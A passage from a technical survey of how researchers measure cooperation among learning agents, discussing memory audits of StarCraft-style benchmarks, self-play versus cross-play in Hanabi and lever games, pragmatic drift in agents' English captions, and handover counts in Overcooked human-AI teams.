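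MAPPO and QMIX came close to solving the task in several cases when p was 1, but they struggled to reach even modest win rates when p was 0 and did hardly better when it was 0.5. This kind of comparison reveals more about teamwork than a single win rate does, because it shows how much worse the team performs when its members know different things. To make up the difference, units would have to learn to inform each other through their movements.

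The original maps remain in use. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) still reports SMAC win rates, counting draws as losses. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026) uses 3s5z_vs_3s6z, which is a better choice than most maps because it is one of the four on which the clock-only policies failed. Each unit is controlled by a separate copy of a program that counts time steps but also reads the unit's local observations and keeps a record of enemies.

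### An audit of 37 scenarios

Other benchmarks could easily have the weakness that Ellis and colleagues found. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) examined 37 scenarios from seven suites to find out whether successful agents had to remember what they had seen and coordinate using private information. For StarCraft, they used SMAX, a separate simulator with its own versions of the SMAC and SMACv2 maps.

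They trained agents with MAPPO and IPPO, a related algorithm in which each agent learns to evaluate its situation separately. For nearly every scenario, they compared agents with and without memory under both algorithms, with ten training runs each. A scenario counted as needing memory if agents with memory earned significantly higher returns and if their actions depended on their history.

Their measure of history use is based on information theory:

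history use = I(h; a | o) ÷ H(a | o)

Here H(a | o) is the uncertainty about an agent's action a given its current observation o, and I(h; a | o) is how much also knowing the agent's history h reduces that uncertainty. The result lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a parcel robot reaches a junction that always looks the same, and turns left on half its trips and right on the other half. An observer who sees only the robot's camera image has 1 bit of uncertainty about which way it will turn. If the observer also knows which label the robot scanned earlier, and the robot follows the label 90 percent of the time, the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits. History use is then (1 − 0.47) ÷ 1 = 0.53. A high value doesn't imply that the memory is useful. If both turns lead round the same pillar and take equally long, remembering the label affects the robot's route but doesn't help it deliver more parcels.

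A similar formula is meant to capture private information, by testing whether agent i's knowledge helps predict the action of agent j:

private information = I(τᵢ, oᵢ; aⱼ | τⱼ, oⱼ) ÷ H(aⱼ | τⱼ, oⱼ)

In this formula, τ is an agent's record of its earlier observations and actions. Tessera and colleagues also measured *directed influence*, which is how much one agent's past helps predict another agent's next action when the other agent's own past is already known. They measured *simultaneous coupling* as how closely two agents' actions at the same step are related, given both agents' current observations.

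Estimates of these measures are rarely exactly zero, so Tessera and colleagues shuffled each agent's actions within an episode and recalculated the measures for comparison. They counted a property as present if the real value exceeded the average shuffled value for at least one agent under at least one training method. The table shows how many scenarios met each criterion.

| Suite | Memory raises returns | Private information | Simultaneous coupling | Directed influence |
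|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE (simple moving particles) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MaBrax (several agents move one body) | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi (card game) | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Overcooked (kitchen game) | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
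| Overcooked V2 | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| All | 16 of 37 | 26 of 37 | 24 of 37 | 30 of 37 |

Agents' actions detectably depended on their history in all 37 scenarios, but memory raised returns in only 16. Tessera and colleagues conclude that success on these benchmarks rarely requires the reasoning that makes Dec-POMDPs hard, so researchers may be too optimistic about their progress.

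MPE was the only suite in which every scenario met all four criteria, though it contributed only three. Directed influence was highest in the scenario where a speaker that can't move sees which landmark is the goal and guides a listener through a very narrow message channel. History use and private information were highest in the scenario where agents spread out over different landmarks without messages. In the third, a wider channel made information about the goal available at every step, so agents relied less on their history, though memory still raised their returns. The same algorithm produced different kinds of coordination depending on what each agent could see.

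### How far to trust the measures

Memory looks least important in Overcooked, which supplies 16 of the 37 scenarios but none of those that needed memory. In the other suites, memory raised returns in 16 of 21 scenarios, including all 12 StarCraft-style maps, so "rarely" fits the benchmarks as a whole but not SMAX. Agents can also see everything in the five original Overcooked layouts, so results there provide little evidence of how well agents cope with hidden information.

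The estimates of history use are less reliable than the comparison of returns. An agent without memory acts only on its current observation, so its history use should be zero. Yet on one Overcooked layout, the estimate was 0.17 for agents without memory and 0.09 for agents with it. Shuffling doesn't remove this error, because it also breaks the link between an agent's actions and its current observation. Agents without memory could therefore exceed the shuffled value just by reacting to what they currently observe.

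The private-information formula has a more basic problem, because its exact value is zero for any team whose members act separately. In a Dec-POMDP, agent j chooses its action from its own record and current observation, perhaps with some independent randomness. Anyone who knows that record and observation can't predict the action any better by learning what agent i has seen. A positive estimate must therefore come from approximations in the calculation. Simultaneous coupling should also be zero between agents without memory, and most of the estimates for all agents were only about 0.01 or 0.02.

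Tessera and colleagues cite results from Overcooked as support for the private-information measure, which rose from 20 percent of layouts in the original game to 82 percent in a version designed to hide information from teammates. The estimates evidently reflect some difference between the two versions, but nothing in the formula indicates that the difference is private information.

Directed influence doesn't have this problem, because it leaves out agent j's current observation, which may show something agent i has just done. But it can still be positive when neither agent affects the other. If a lorry arrives at the depot and robot A sees it slightly before robot B, A's record helps predict B's next move, even though B is reacting to the lorry. In the audit's decision rule, Tessera and colleagues describe a positive result as a sign of "genuine causal influence", but they acknowledge elsewhere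 that their measures show statistical dependence, not cause and effect.

### Cooperation without memory

Even a perfect measure of memory would not measure cooperation. By Doran's definition, two robots cooperate when they carry a crate that neither could lift alone. If both can see the crate, each other and the way ahead, neither has to remember anything. Similarly, in the Overcooked layout called Forced Coordination, neither cook can reach everything needed to make and serve a soup, so they have to pass items to each other, but memory made no difference to the typical return. A task can also require memory without cooperation, as when a robot is alone in a maze.

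Tessera and colleagues mostly avoid this confusion, since they ask whether benchmarks test coordination under partial information. Their 43 percent figure doesn't support the different claim that agents in the other scenarios don't cooperate, and neither does the rest of the audit. All 37 scenarios are cooperative by Amato's definition, because the agents in each share a reward.

Tessera and colleagues say the results also depend on the training methods. An agent can ignore its memory, so the best policy with memory can't be worse than the best one without it. Yet in nine of the 11 layouts of Overcooked V2, agents with memory typically earned less than those without. The most likely explanation is that networks with memory were harder to train, so better-trained agents might still benefit from memory. The same is possible in Hanabi, a standard test of reasoning about hidden information, where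 the algorithms failed to make good use of memory.

The two sets of StarCraft experiments gave different results on whether agents need memory on the map 3s5z. Samvelyan and colleagues found that they did not when trained with QMIX in the original game. Memory gave a significant advantage with MAPPO and IPPO on the map of the same name in SMAX. The simulator and the algorithms both differed, so the comparison can't show which of them created the need for memory.

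## Agents trained only with copies of themselves

The StarCraft win rates all come from teams whose members trained together. In this arrangement, called *self-play*, researchers train an agent with copies of itself or a fixed set of partners, then test it with the same ones. In *cross-play*, they pair agents from separate training runs. The task and reward stay the same, so if the score drops, the agents had probably learned something that only their own partners could follow.

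Suppose two parcel robots often meet at a narrow doorway. During training, they learn to let the robot from the north go first. A second pair, trained on the same reward with different random numbers, learns to let the robot from the south go first. Neither pair loses time at the door, but when a robot from one pair meets a robot from the other, either both drive forward or both wait. Both rules earn the same reward, so chance decided which one each pair learned. *K-Level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* calls such arbitrary conventions "handshakes" and notes that they are common in the best self-play policies.

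Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the usual formula for two players. If runs A and B each produce a policy for player 1 and a policy for player 2, then:

cross-play score = ½ × [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)]

Here J is the expected return, and A₁ is run A's policy for player 1. Researchers average this score over many pairs of runs and subtract it from the average self-play score. A large gap suggests that the agents depend on private conventions.

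### Ten levers

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) show the problem with a small game in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Two players who can't communicate each choose one of ten levers. They score only if they choose the same lever, with 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. The nine 1-point levers have no labels, so nothing in the game distinguishes them.

Self-play trains agents to choose a lever worth 1 point over one worth 0.9. Each training run settles on one of the nine 1-point levers by chance, so two separate runs settle on the same one only a ninth of the time. The table shows the expected payoff for each choice and partner.

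| Choice | A copy | A partner from another self-play run | A partner that chooses the 0.9 lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 1-point lever | 1 | 1 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.11 | 0 |
| The 0.9 lever | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

The 0.9 lever is therefore a good choice only if at least a small share of partners also choose it. If a share q of partners choose it and the rest spread evenly over the other nine levers, its expected reward is 0.9q, and that of each other lever is (1 − q) ÷ 9. The 0.9 lever is then better when q is above about 0.11.

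*Other-Play* trains agents to choose the 0.9 lever. Ordinary self-play maximizes J(π₁, π₂), the return of two policies that learn together. Other-Play maximizes the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)), where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine identical levers, so an agent that always pulls lever 3 matches its partner only a ninth of the time. φ leaves the 0.9 lever in place because its payoff is different. Over 30 training runs, Other-Play agents chose the 0.9 lever with both their training partners and new ones. Self-play agents earned 1 point in training but failed to coordinate with new partners afterwards.

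Ranking the two methods by self-play score would put them in the wrong order for anyone who expects their agents to meet new partners. Hu and colleagues call working with such partners *zero-shot coordination*. Designers may agree beforehand on a general training method, but not on a strategy for the particular game. This agreement matters because an Other-Play agent earns nothing in the lever game when its partner was trained by self-play. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) analyses a two-stage lever game where Other-Play alone is not enough, and adds a rule for breaking ties between equally good policies.

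### Hanabi with a new partner

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They use a limited number of hints to tell each other which cards have a certain colour or number, and try to build five stacks of five cards in order, for a maximum of 25 points. Three misplayed cards end the game.

Hu and colleagues started from the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), at the time the best method for training agents to play Hanabi. They also tried adding a training task in which agents predicted whether their own cards were playable. For each method, they trained twelve agents, using four network designs with three random seeds each (the numbers used to generate a run's random choices).

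| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores differ by less than 0.2 points in self-play but by almost 20 in cross-play. In one mismatch between SAD agents, a player hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took this to mean "play your second card".

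Other-Play prevents this kind of convention by shuffling the colours separately for each player. According to *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022), there are 120 possible orders. But an agent can still use a hint of *any* colour to mean "play your fifth card", because shuffling the colours doesn't change that rule. One of the Other-Play agents learned this rule and was the worst partner for the others.

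In a small test by Hu and colleagues, 20 members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points at Hanabi with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. A third mistake ended 45 percent of the games with the Other-Play agent and 85 percent of those with the self-play agent, but teams kept the points they had earned. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* scores such games as zero, so results from different papers may not be comparable. The benchmark *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) uses stand-ins for human players, built from more than 100,000 human games, and also concludes that self-play training does not solve coordination with people.

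The best cross-play results in Hanabi now seem to come from a simpler change to ordinary self-play. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) trained agents with IPPO, one of the two algorithms in Tessera and colleagues' audit, and gave them a larger bonus for acting randomly. After training, they removed the randomness by having each agent always take its most likely action. They describe cross-play between seeds as "close to perfect" and better than the specialized methods, including Other-Play.

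They explain why randomness can help with a game in which two players choose among three actions and both receive the payoff shown.

| | Partner: 1 | Partner: 2 | Partner: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Action 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Action 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two copies do best if both choose action 1 or both choose action 2. When agents from many separate runs are paired, half the pairs match and half don't, so the average payoff is 0. If the bonus makes both players act almost at random during training, actions 1 and 2 each earn (2 − 2 + 1) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.33, while action 3 earns 1, so the agents in every run come to favour action 3. Forkel and colleagues prove that, in an idealized version of the training, a large enough bonus leads to the same policy from any starting point.

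That policy need not be good. The same calculation suggests the method would fail in the lever game. With a partner that pulls levers at random, a 1-point lever earns 0.1 on average and the 0.9 lever only 0.09, so agents would favour the nine 1-point levers, which they can't tell apart. If they then chose among those nine at random, they would score 0.11 with copies and strangers alike. The gap between self-play and cross-play would be zero even though the agents played badly, so the gap is informative only alongside the scores themselves. Forkel and colleagues found something similar in Yokai, a newer cooperative game, where agents played extremely poorly when there was enough randomness to make all runs agree.

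### What counts as a different partner

Designers usually want to know whether agents built by different teams can work together. Cross-play between seeds is a substitute that is easier to run. Wolski and colleagues checked how well it works by training Other-Play agents on Yokai with 22 variants of the code. They discarded the 11 variants that did badly in self-play. The remaining agents scored an average of 4.89 with partners from the same variant and 4.85 with partners from another, so the code differences had little effect. But one team wrote all the variants, and the test covered only one game and one method. In Hu and colleagues' Hanabi experiments, more complicated networks led to more varied strategies and lower cross-play scores.

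A small programming choice can also act as a convention. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif, Atif and colleagues, 2026) trained pairs of predators to chase prey on a grid. An agent that values several actions equally needs a rule for choosing among them, and agents that share the rule may coordinate without having learned to. On the larger of two grids, the default rule for breaking ties determined which of two learning methods performed better.

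In this experiment, Atif and colleagues use "self-play" in yet another sense, for predators and prey that learn by the same method, and "cross-play" for those that learn by different methods. In both cases, each predator still hunts with the partner it trained with, so the comparison would not reveal a private convention between predators. They test for that separately by swapping in partners from other runs.

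### Ordinary English with a private meaning

Private conventions can develop even when agents communicate in correct English. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, trained a speaker and a listener on a game with two cartoon scenes. The speaker describes one scene, the target, and the listener has to pick it out. Both agents receive the same reward, positive if the listener is right and negative if it is wrong.

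When the agents invented their own code, which was clearly not English, the listener chose correctly 98 percent of the time. People who received the same messages were right only half the time, no better than guessing. In a more revealing experiment, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had already written for the target, so every message was fluent and true. Lazaridou and colleagues varied how much of the two agents the reward could change.

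| What the reward could change | Training partner's success | Human listener's success |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker's choice of caption | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| That choice and the speaker's image processing | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| That choice and both agents' image processing | 0.96 | 0.88 |

In one test, the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both images. A person could only guess which image was meant, but the speaker's training partner picked the right one. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the agents had come to use the sentence to mean something more specific, perhaps that Mike's hat was yellow or that the target image was darker.

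They call this *pragmatic drift*, a gap between how a person interprets a message and how the speaker expects the listener to interpret it. They distinguish it from *structural drift*, in which the language becomes ungrammatical, and *semantic drift*, in which words stop matching the picture, as when one speaker used "tree" for the ground. A program can check grammar and compare a message with existing captions, but neither check would flag "Mike has a hat".

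Lazaridou and colleagues roughly measure pragmatic drift by subtracting the human success rate from the training partner's. This difference rises from −0.04 to 0.08 between the first and last rows of the table. Two-thirds of the change comes from the partner's improvement and one-third from the decline in human understanding. The measure also reflects skill, since people initially understood the captions better than the partner did. Even so, the two success rates moved in opposite directions, and anyone who tracked only the partner's would have seen communication steadily improve.

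One remedy is to train the speaker with a listener that has already learned from human captions and no longer changes, so that the two can't develop a code together. For one speaker that chose among computer-generated captions, this raised success with human listeners from 0.81 to 0.86. That speaker still did better with the fixed listener (0.93), so it may have adapted to that listener's quirks. Success with human listeners rose from 0.86 to 0.87 for another speaker that chose among captions, and fell from 0.71 to 0.68 for one that learned captioning and the game at the same time.

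### One network for 900 agents

Copies can also stop cooperating as they train together. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) placed 900 agents on a square grid, where each repeatedly played a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. Two cooperators get 1 point each and two defectors get 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 + D and the cooperator gets −D, where D sets how harsh the game is.

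All 900 agents used the same neural network to choose their moves. Its only input was the last moves of the agent and its neighbours. Each agent's reward was its own average payoff, not a shared one, so this would not be a cooperative problem under Amato's definition. Weng and Lee measured cooperation as the percentage of cooperative moves.

During training, a parameter called the temperature determined how randomly the agents chose. At a high temperature they chose almost evenly between the two moves, and at a low one they usually chose the move with the higher estimated value. The temperature fell over 95,000 steps. Learning then stopped, and Weng and Lee counted the agents' moves in a 5,000-step test. They ran each configuration with 30 seeds. Populations that had explored more during training cooperated less in the test, especially when D was high.

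Weng and Lee blame the shared network. Every agent's experience goes into one common memory, and the network learns from random samples of it. A random move by one agent changes what its neighbours experience, so the noise spreads into the training of all 900 agents. The meaning of an observation also changes over time. Early in training, four cooperating neighbours may be a sign of stable cooperation. Later, they may be a passing accident among defectors, but the network receives the same input. As exploration increased, the difference between the estimated values of cooperating and defecting shrank towards zero, which left the network with little preference between the two moves. The estimates stayed within a normal range, so training had not broken down.

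Cooperation still declined when Weng and Lee changed the network size, memory size, discount factor, loss function and optimizer, and when they increased the population to 2,500. Giving the network both the current temperature and the stage of training kept cooperation steady as exploration rose, which supports the explanation that cooperation had declined because the network lacked this information. Giving it only one of the two was less reliable.

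Splitting the agents into ten random groups, each with its own network, gave less convincing support. Cooperation partly recovered at high exploration, but these agents cooperated so little overall that Weng and Lee set the threshold for collapse at 15 percent of moves, compared with 55 percent for the single network. Sharing one network may have made cooperation more sensitive to exploration, but the agents that shared one also cooperated much more to begin with.

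Two other arrangements with four neighbours per agent, one of them random, gave nearly the same results as the grid. The abstract says that random networks eliminate cooperation, but in the detailed results cooperation disappeared only in a "small-world" network, which has some long-distance links.

The shrinking difference in values is evidence against the simpler explanation that exploration taught the agents to defect. An agent earns exactly D more in a given round by defecting, whatever its neighbours do. At D = 0.25, agents that had learned only the payoffs of a single round should therefore value defecting about 0.25 higher than cooperating, but the agents valued the two almost equally. Weng and Lee reject incentives as the cause because the payoffs stayed the same. This is weaker evidence, because agents that explore more could still learn those payoffs better.

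The finding that cooperation fell even with exploration switched off is less certain. The main tests kept the temperature at 0.10, where an agent that values cooperating 0.02 higher than defecting still defects 45 percent of the time. Weng and Lee also report a test in which agents always took the higher-valued move, and cooperation again fell as exploration during training rose. But they give the temperature for this test as 1, which by their own formula makes choices more random. The result supports their claim only if that figure is an error in the text. If they did use a temperature of 1, they would need to rerun the trained networks without any randomness.

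More randomness during training helped the Hanabi agents but hurt the Prisoner's Dilemma agents. Differences between the games help explain this. Hanabi players share a reward, and the randomness discouraged conventions that new partners couldn't follow. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent has its own reward, and cooperation probably depends on neighbours responding predictably to each other. "Cooperation" also means the score with a new partner in Hanabi, but the share of cooperative moves among copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

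### When copies are the right partners

Self-play can be a fairer test than cross-play when agents will only meet copies of themselves. If a warehouse installs the same trained policy in all its robots, the doorway rule works every time two of them meet. A cross-play test would penalize the robots for failing in a situation that never arises. Similarly, copies playing the lever game would lose a tenth of a point each time they chose the 0.9 lever. Self-play no longer tests the actual job if people or other companies' robots share the building, or if the owner installs a separately retrained policy in half the fleet.

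Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, similarly count pairing two instances of one language model as self-play, because providers may optimize a model to work with copies of itself, for example when several instances handle parts of one job. But their experiments show that identical models don't necessarily share a convention.

In their main game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. Both players get 10 points if Bob is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Either can also end the game for a small reward. If both know that "on" means cat, they earn 10. If each chooses a meaning at random, they average 0, so strangers do better by removing the wall, which guarantees them 5.

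Gemini 3 Pro always used "on" for cat, which worked with another copy of itself. When GPT-5.2 played Bob, however, it took "on" to mean dog, and each model described its own reading as the natural one. Playing as Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75 percent of the time. When the prompt said that its partner was an identical copy, it did so only about 5 percent of the time and otherwise switched on the light whichever animal it saw, so Bob could not learn from the light which animal it was. Among newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2, while Claude Opus 5 did so more often when it reasoned for longer.

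The parcel robots share a doorway rule because they practised together until one rule worked. These language models were copies, so they had reason to expect a shared convention, but they had only a description of the game and no practice from which to form one. When Hayler and colleagues asked models to write a program for both players, the two halves of each program usually worked together. Halves from different programs worked together less well, even when the same model had written both.

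Hayler and colleagues then added an instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions. The models now consistently removed the wall in the cat-and-dog game. But in games where players could have worked out a convention during play, the same instruction made the models keep choosing the safe option.

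## Task score as the measure of cooperation with people

Many agents will have to work with people rather than copies of themselves. Researchers often test this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks make and serve soup. Carroll, Shah and colleagues built this version for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) because they wanted a task where coordination is difficult but learning algorithms work well.

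To make a soup, the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, transfer the soup to a dish and carry it to a serving area. Each delivery gives both cooks 20 points. How much the cooks need each other depends on the kitchen's layout. In *Counter Circuit*, a cook can carry onions around a counter or pass them across it to a partner near the pot. In *Forced Coordination*, neither cook can serve a soup alone.

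Carroll and colleagues added up the reward over 400 steps and used the total "as a proxy for coordination ability", because they thought a team needed good coordination to score highly in this game. Researchers still use this proxy. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) uses the team's total reward both as the agents' objective and as the measure of how well they work with a model of a human partner.

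### Cooks that trained without people

Carroll and colleagues trained some agents in self-play and others with a model of a human cook built from recordings of people playing together. They then paired every agent with a second human model, built from different recordings. The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with the second human model.

A test with 60 real people showed the same pattern more weakly. The agents trained with a human model scored higher than the self-play agents in three of the five kitchens and about the same as the best self-play agents in the other two. Carroll and colleagues guess that people narrowed the gap by learning the agents' habits. In one kitchen, self-play agents kept trying to move in one direction and colliding with the person until the person gave way.

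In this experiment, the score was a reasonable measure because, as in cross-play, only the partner changed. A single score with a single partner is much harder to interpret, as the 2019 experiments illustrate. In most kitchens, agents that trained with a competent human model from the start never learned to play well, because the model earned the reward for them, so Carroll and colleagues had to begin with self-play and phase the human model in. Even then, in one version of a kitchen called Asymmetric Advantages, the trained agent left most of the hard work to its partner, much like the parcel robot in the side bay.

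The imbalance can also run the other way. In a study with human players, *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) used an agent that could do most of the cooking by itself. People tended to deliver the dishes and leave the onions to the agent, but this made no visible difference to the team's score.

Average scores are also a poor guide to how an agent behaves in unusual situations. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) tested Overcooked agents in situations that ordinary games rarely reach, such as a partner who has stopped playing or counters covered in onions. None of the agents trained by deep reinforcement learning scored above 65 percent on these tests. Starting the training games from more varied positions made agents more robust but lowered their average reward.

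Carroll and colleagues used a different idea of cooperation when they cleaned their data. They inspected the games and called a game non-cooperative if the participant wasn't trying to make soup. Some participants mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to find out where it would break. The researchers removed these games, along with broken recordings, 41 in all. With every game included, the agents trained with a human model no longer beat the self-play agents by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.06), though they still beat agents trained in a small population.

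### Required and optional cooperation

Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Helping Whom*, examined what the task score does not measure. They first distinguish tasks that need every team member, such as Forced Coordination, from tasks that one member could complete alone, such as Counter Circuit. Cooperation is *required* in the first kind and *optional* in the second (they call it "non-required").

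Six soups in Counter Circuit earn 120 points whether the cooks passed every onion across the counter or one cook did all the work, as one of the parcel robots did. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) observes that many different joint plans in Overcooked can earn similar returns.

Biswas and colleagues also explain why training tends to produce agents that cook alone. Passing an onion by putting it on the counter helps only if the partner picks it up, and early in training the partner seldom does. Agents therefore rarely benefit from passing and settle on strategies that don't depend on it. Such an agent may not respond when it later works with a person who does pass onions.

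One way around the problem is to use only kitchens where a high score requires both cooks. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) chooses its kitchens this way to exclude "independent solo routines". A required handover doesn't guarantee two independent partners, though. *DuoCook* (2026), a benchmark for models that plan from images, includes kitchens with mandatory handovers, but one model controls both cooks. Its score measures how well the model plans for two bodies, not whether it can understand a partner that makes its own decisions, as the benchmark's description acknowledges.

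### One onion across the counter

To measure how the cooks interact, Biswas and colleagues describe every action in the style of STRIPS, a planning formalism from 1971. Each action has *preconditions*, facts that must be true before a cook can take it, and *effects*, facts that it makes true or false. Two actions by different cooks form an *interdependence* if a fact that one action makes true is a precondition of the other. The cook who acts first is the giver, and the other is the receiver. The object that links them might be an onion or a dish.

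An interdependence is *constructive* if it meets two conditions:

1. It is goal-reaching, which means that the object's final state is part of the team's goal.
2. It is non-looping, which means that the giver never gets the object back in the same state, and the receiver never had it in that state before.

Suppose a person playing Counter Circuit takes an onion from the dispenser and puts it on the counter, which makes the fact "onion on counter" true. Biswas and colleagues call this action a *trigger* because it gives the partner an opportunity to respond. The agent, on the other side of the counter, picks up the onion, which it could do only because the onion was there, so the two actions are interdependent. The agent drops the onion into the pot, two more onions follow, and one of the cooks serves the soup. The handover adds one to the constructive count because the onion ended up in a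 served soup and never returned to the person.

The same first action can lead to other results, as the table shows.

| After the person puts the onion on the counter | Result under the definition |
|---|---|
| The agent puts it in the pot and the team serves the soup | One constructive interdependence |
| The agent moves it to another counter, where it stays | One non-constructive interdependence |
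| The agent picks it up and puts it back, and the person takes it again | Two non-constructive interdependencies |
| The agent never touches it | No interdependence, one trigger not accepted |

### Four agents and four kinds of partner

Biswas and colleagues tested four published agents, COLE, FCP, HSP and MEP, all designed to work with unfamiliar partners. Their training methods first use self-play to create a varied population of cooks, then train the main agent with partners drawn from it. The main agent learns primarily from the task reward, which is also the usual measure of its success.

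Each agent played with a scripted cook, a copy of itself, models of human players, and real people. The scripted cook worked in Counter Circuit and put onions on the counter for the agent to collect, cook and serve. Over 50 runs, HSP and FCP accepted none of its triggers and delivered no soup. MEP left 75.55 percent of the triggers unaccepted, and COLE left 88.88 percent. COLE averaged 0.60 constructive interdependencies, compared with 4.425 if both cooks had followed the passing strategy. For MEP, the paper gives 0.83 in its table and 1.83 in its text, with no explanation. Both are far below the 6.59 that the strategy would have produced, so the discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion.

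The task score alone would have revealed the failure of HSP and FCP, because it was zero. The best evidence that the score can mislead comes from games in which agents played with copies of themselves. COLE and HSP both earned 120 points in these games in Counter Circuit, but COLE's games contained an average of 10.23 constructive interdependencies and HSP's only 1.82. At 20 points a soup, that is about 1.7 per soup for COLE and 0.3 for HSP. A researcher who compared only the scores would have judged the two agents equally good at cooperating.

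The human study took place at a university. The paper reports that 36 people played with the agents, but it also describes a pilot with five people and a final sample of 31. The totals match if the 36 include the pilot participants, but the paper doesn't make clear whether the results also include them. The table gives the averages for the games with people.

| Agent | Reward, optional | Constructive, optional | Triggers not accepted, optional | Reward, required | Constructive, required | Triggers not accepted, required |
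|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.21 | 1.89 | 70.05% | 56.87 | 11.37 | 38.34% |
| MEP | 50 | 0.92 | 82.39% | 44.1 | 8.69 | 39.82% |
| HSP | 41.11 | 1.38 | 80.85% | 60.55 | 12.05 | 40.58% |
| FCP | 22.55 | 0.97 | 98.41% | 35.34 | 7.06 | 36.84% |

Where cooperation was optional, the agents failed to act on 70 to 98 percent of people's triggers. Biswas and colleagues describe these as rejected attempts to cooperate, but some may not have been attempts to cooperate, because any onion on a counter can count as a trigger. A cook can hold only one object, so a person holding an onion has to put it down before fetching a dish. An unaccepted trigger also doesn't always mean that the agent was unwilling to cooperate. The agents left 37 to 41 percent of triggers unaccepted even in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can score without the other. Still, the difference between the two kitchens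 is large, and it fits the results of the scripted test, in which every onion on the counter was meant for the agent.

### Why the correlations differ

Reward and constructive interdependence had a correlation of 0.81 in the games that required cooperation and 0.19 in those where it was optional. (A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect positive linear relationship, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.) Biswas and colleagues conclude that the task score is a reliable proxy for cooperation only when cooperation is required.

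The conclusion is sensible, but the higher correlation may result almost entirely from how interdependencies are counted. A soup takes three onions and a dish. If all four have to cross the counter in Forced Coordination, every soup served adds four constructive interdependencies, however well the cooks work together. The averages in the table fit this almost exactly. COLE's teams earned 56.87 points, equivalent to 2.84 soups, and had 11.37 constructive interdependencies, or 4.0 per soup. The other three agents' teams each had between 3.9 and 4.0 per soup. In this kitchen, the new measure is therefore close to a second count of the soups and can't add much information about teamwork beyond the reward.

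The results with optional cooperation are more informative, because a team can make the same number of soups with many handovers or none. But the case that worries Biswas and colleagues most, a team with a high score and little cooperation, was less common among human-AI teams than their discussion suggests. When Carroll and colleagues screened their recordings of human pairs, they dropped those that earned less than roughly what one person could earn alone. For Counter Circuit they set this threshold at 180 points in about 1,200 steps, or 60 points in 400. If the later games lasted 400 steps, only COLE's teams did better on average than one competent person working alone. The other teams had few handovers, but their scores were low too. This estimate is rough, since they also set a threshold of 160 points for Forced Coordination, where one person alone can't deliver anything. The best individual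 teams did combine a high score with little cooperation. One person and COLE earned 120 points with 3.79 constructive interdependencies.

The exact numbers also need caution. Biswas and colleagues write that non-constructive interdependencies outnumbered constructive ones in every self-play result for Counter Circuit, but their table shows more constructive ones for COLE (10.23, against 6.58 non-constructive). MEP's constructive counts are the same with copies of itself as with human models (1.05 in one kitchen and 29.5 in the other), even though its rewards differ, so the matching counts look like a copying error. The paper also describes the task as delivering three soups, but several teams earned enough points for six or more. The study used only one kitchen for each kind of cooperation, so a replication would ideally use several.

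### What a handover count can miss

Constructive interdependence is also a numerical definition of cooperation, so it can diverge from the concept in the same way as the task score. The table compares four invented teams that each deliver six soups in a kitchen where cooperation is optional.

| Team | Task score | Constructive interdependencies |
|---|---|---|
| Each cook makes three soups from start to finish | 120 | 0 |
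| One cook makes all six while the other stands idle | 120 | 0 |
| One cook passes all 18 onions across the counter, which saves a long walk | 120 | 18 |
| One cook puts all 18 onions down beside the pot, for the other to drop in | 120 | 18 |

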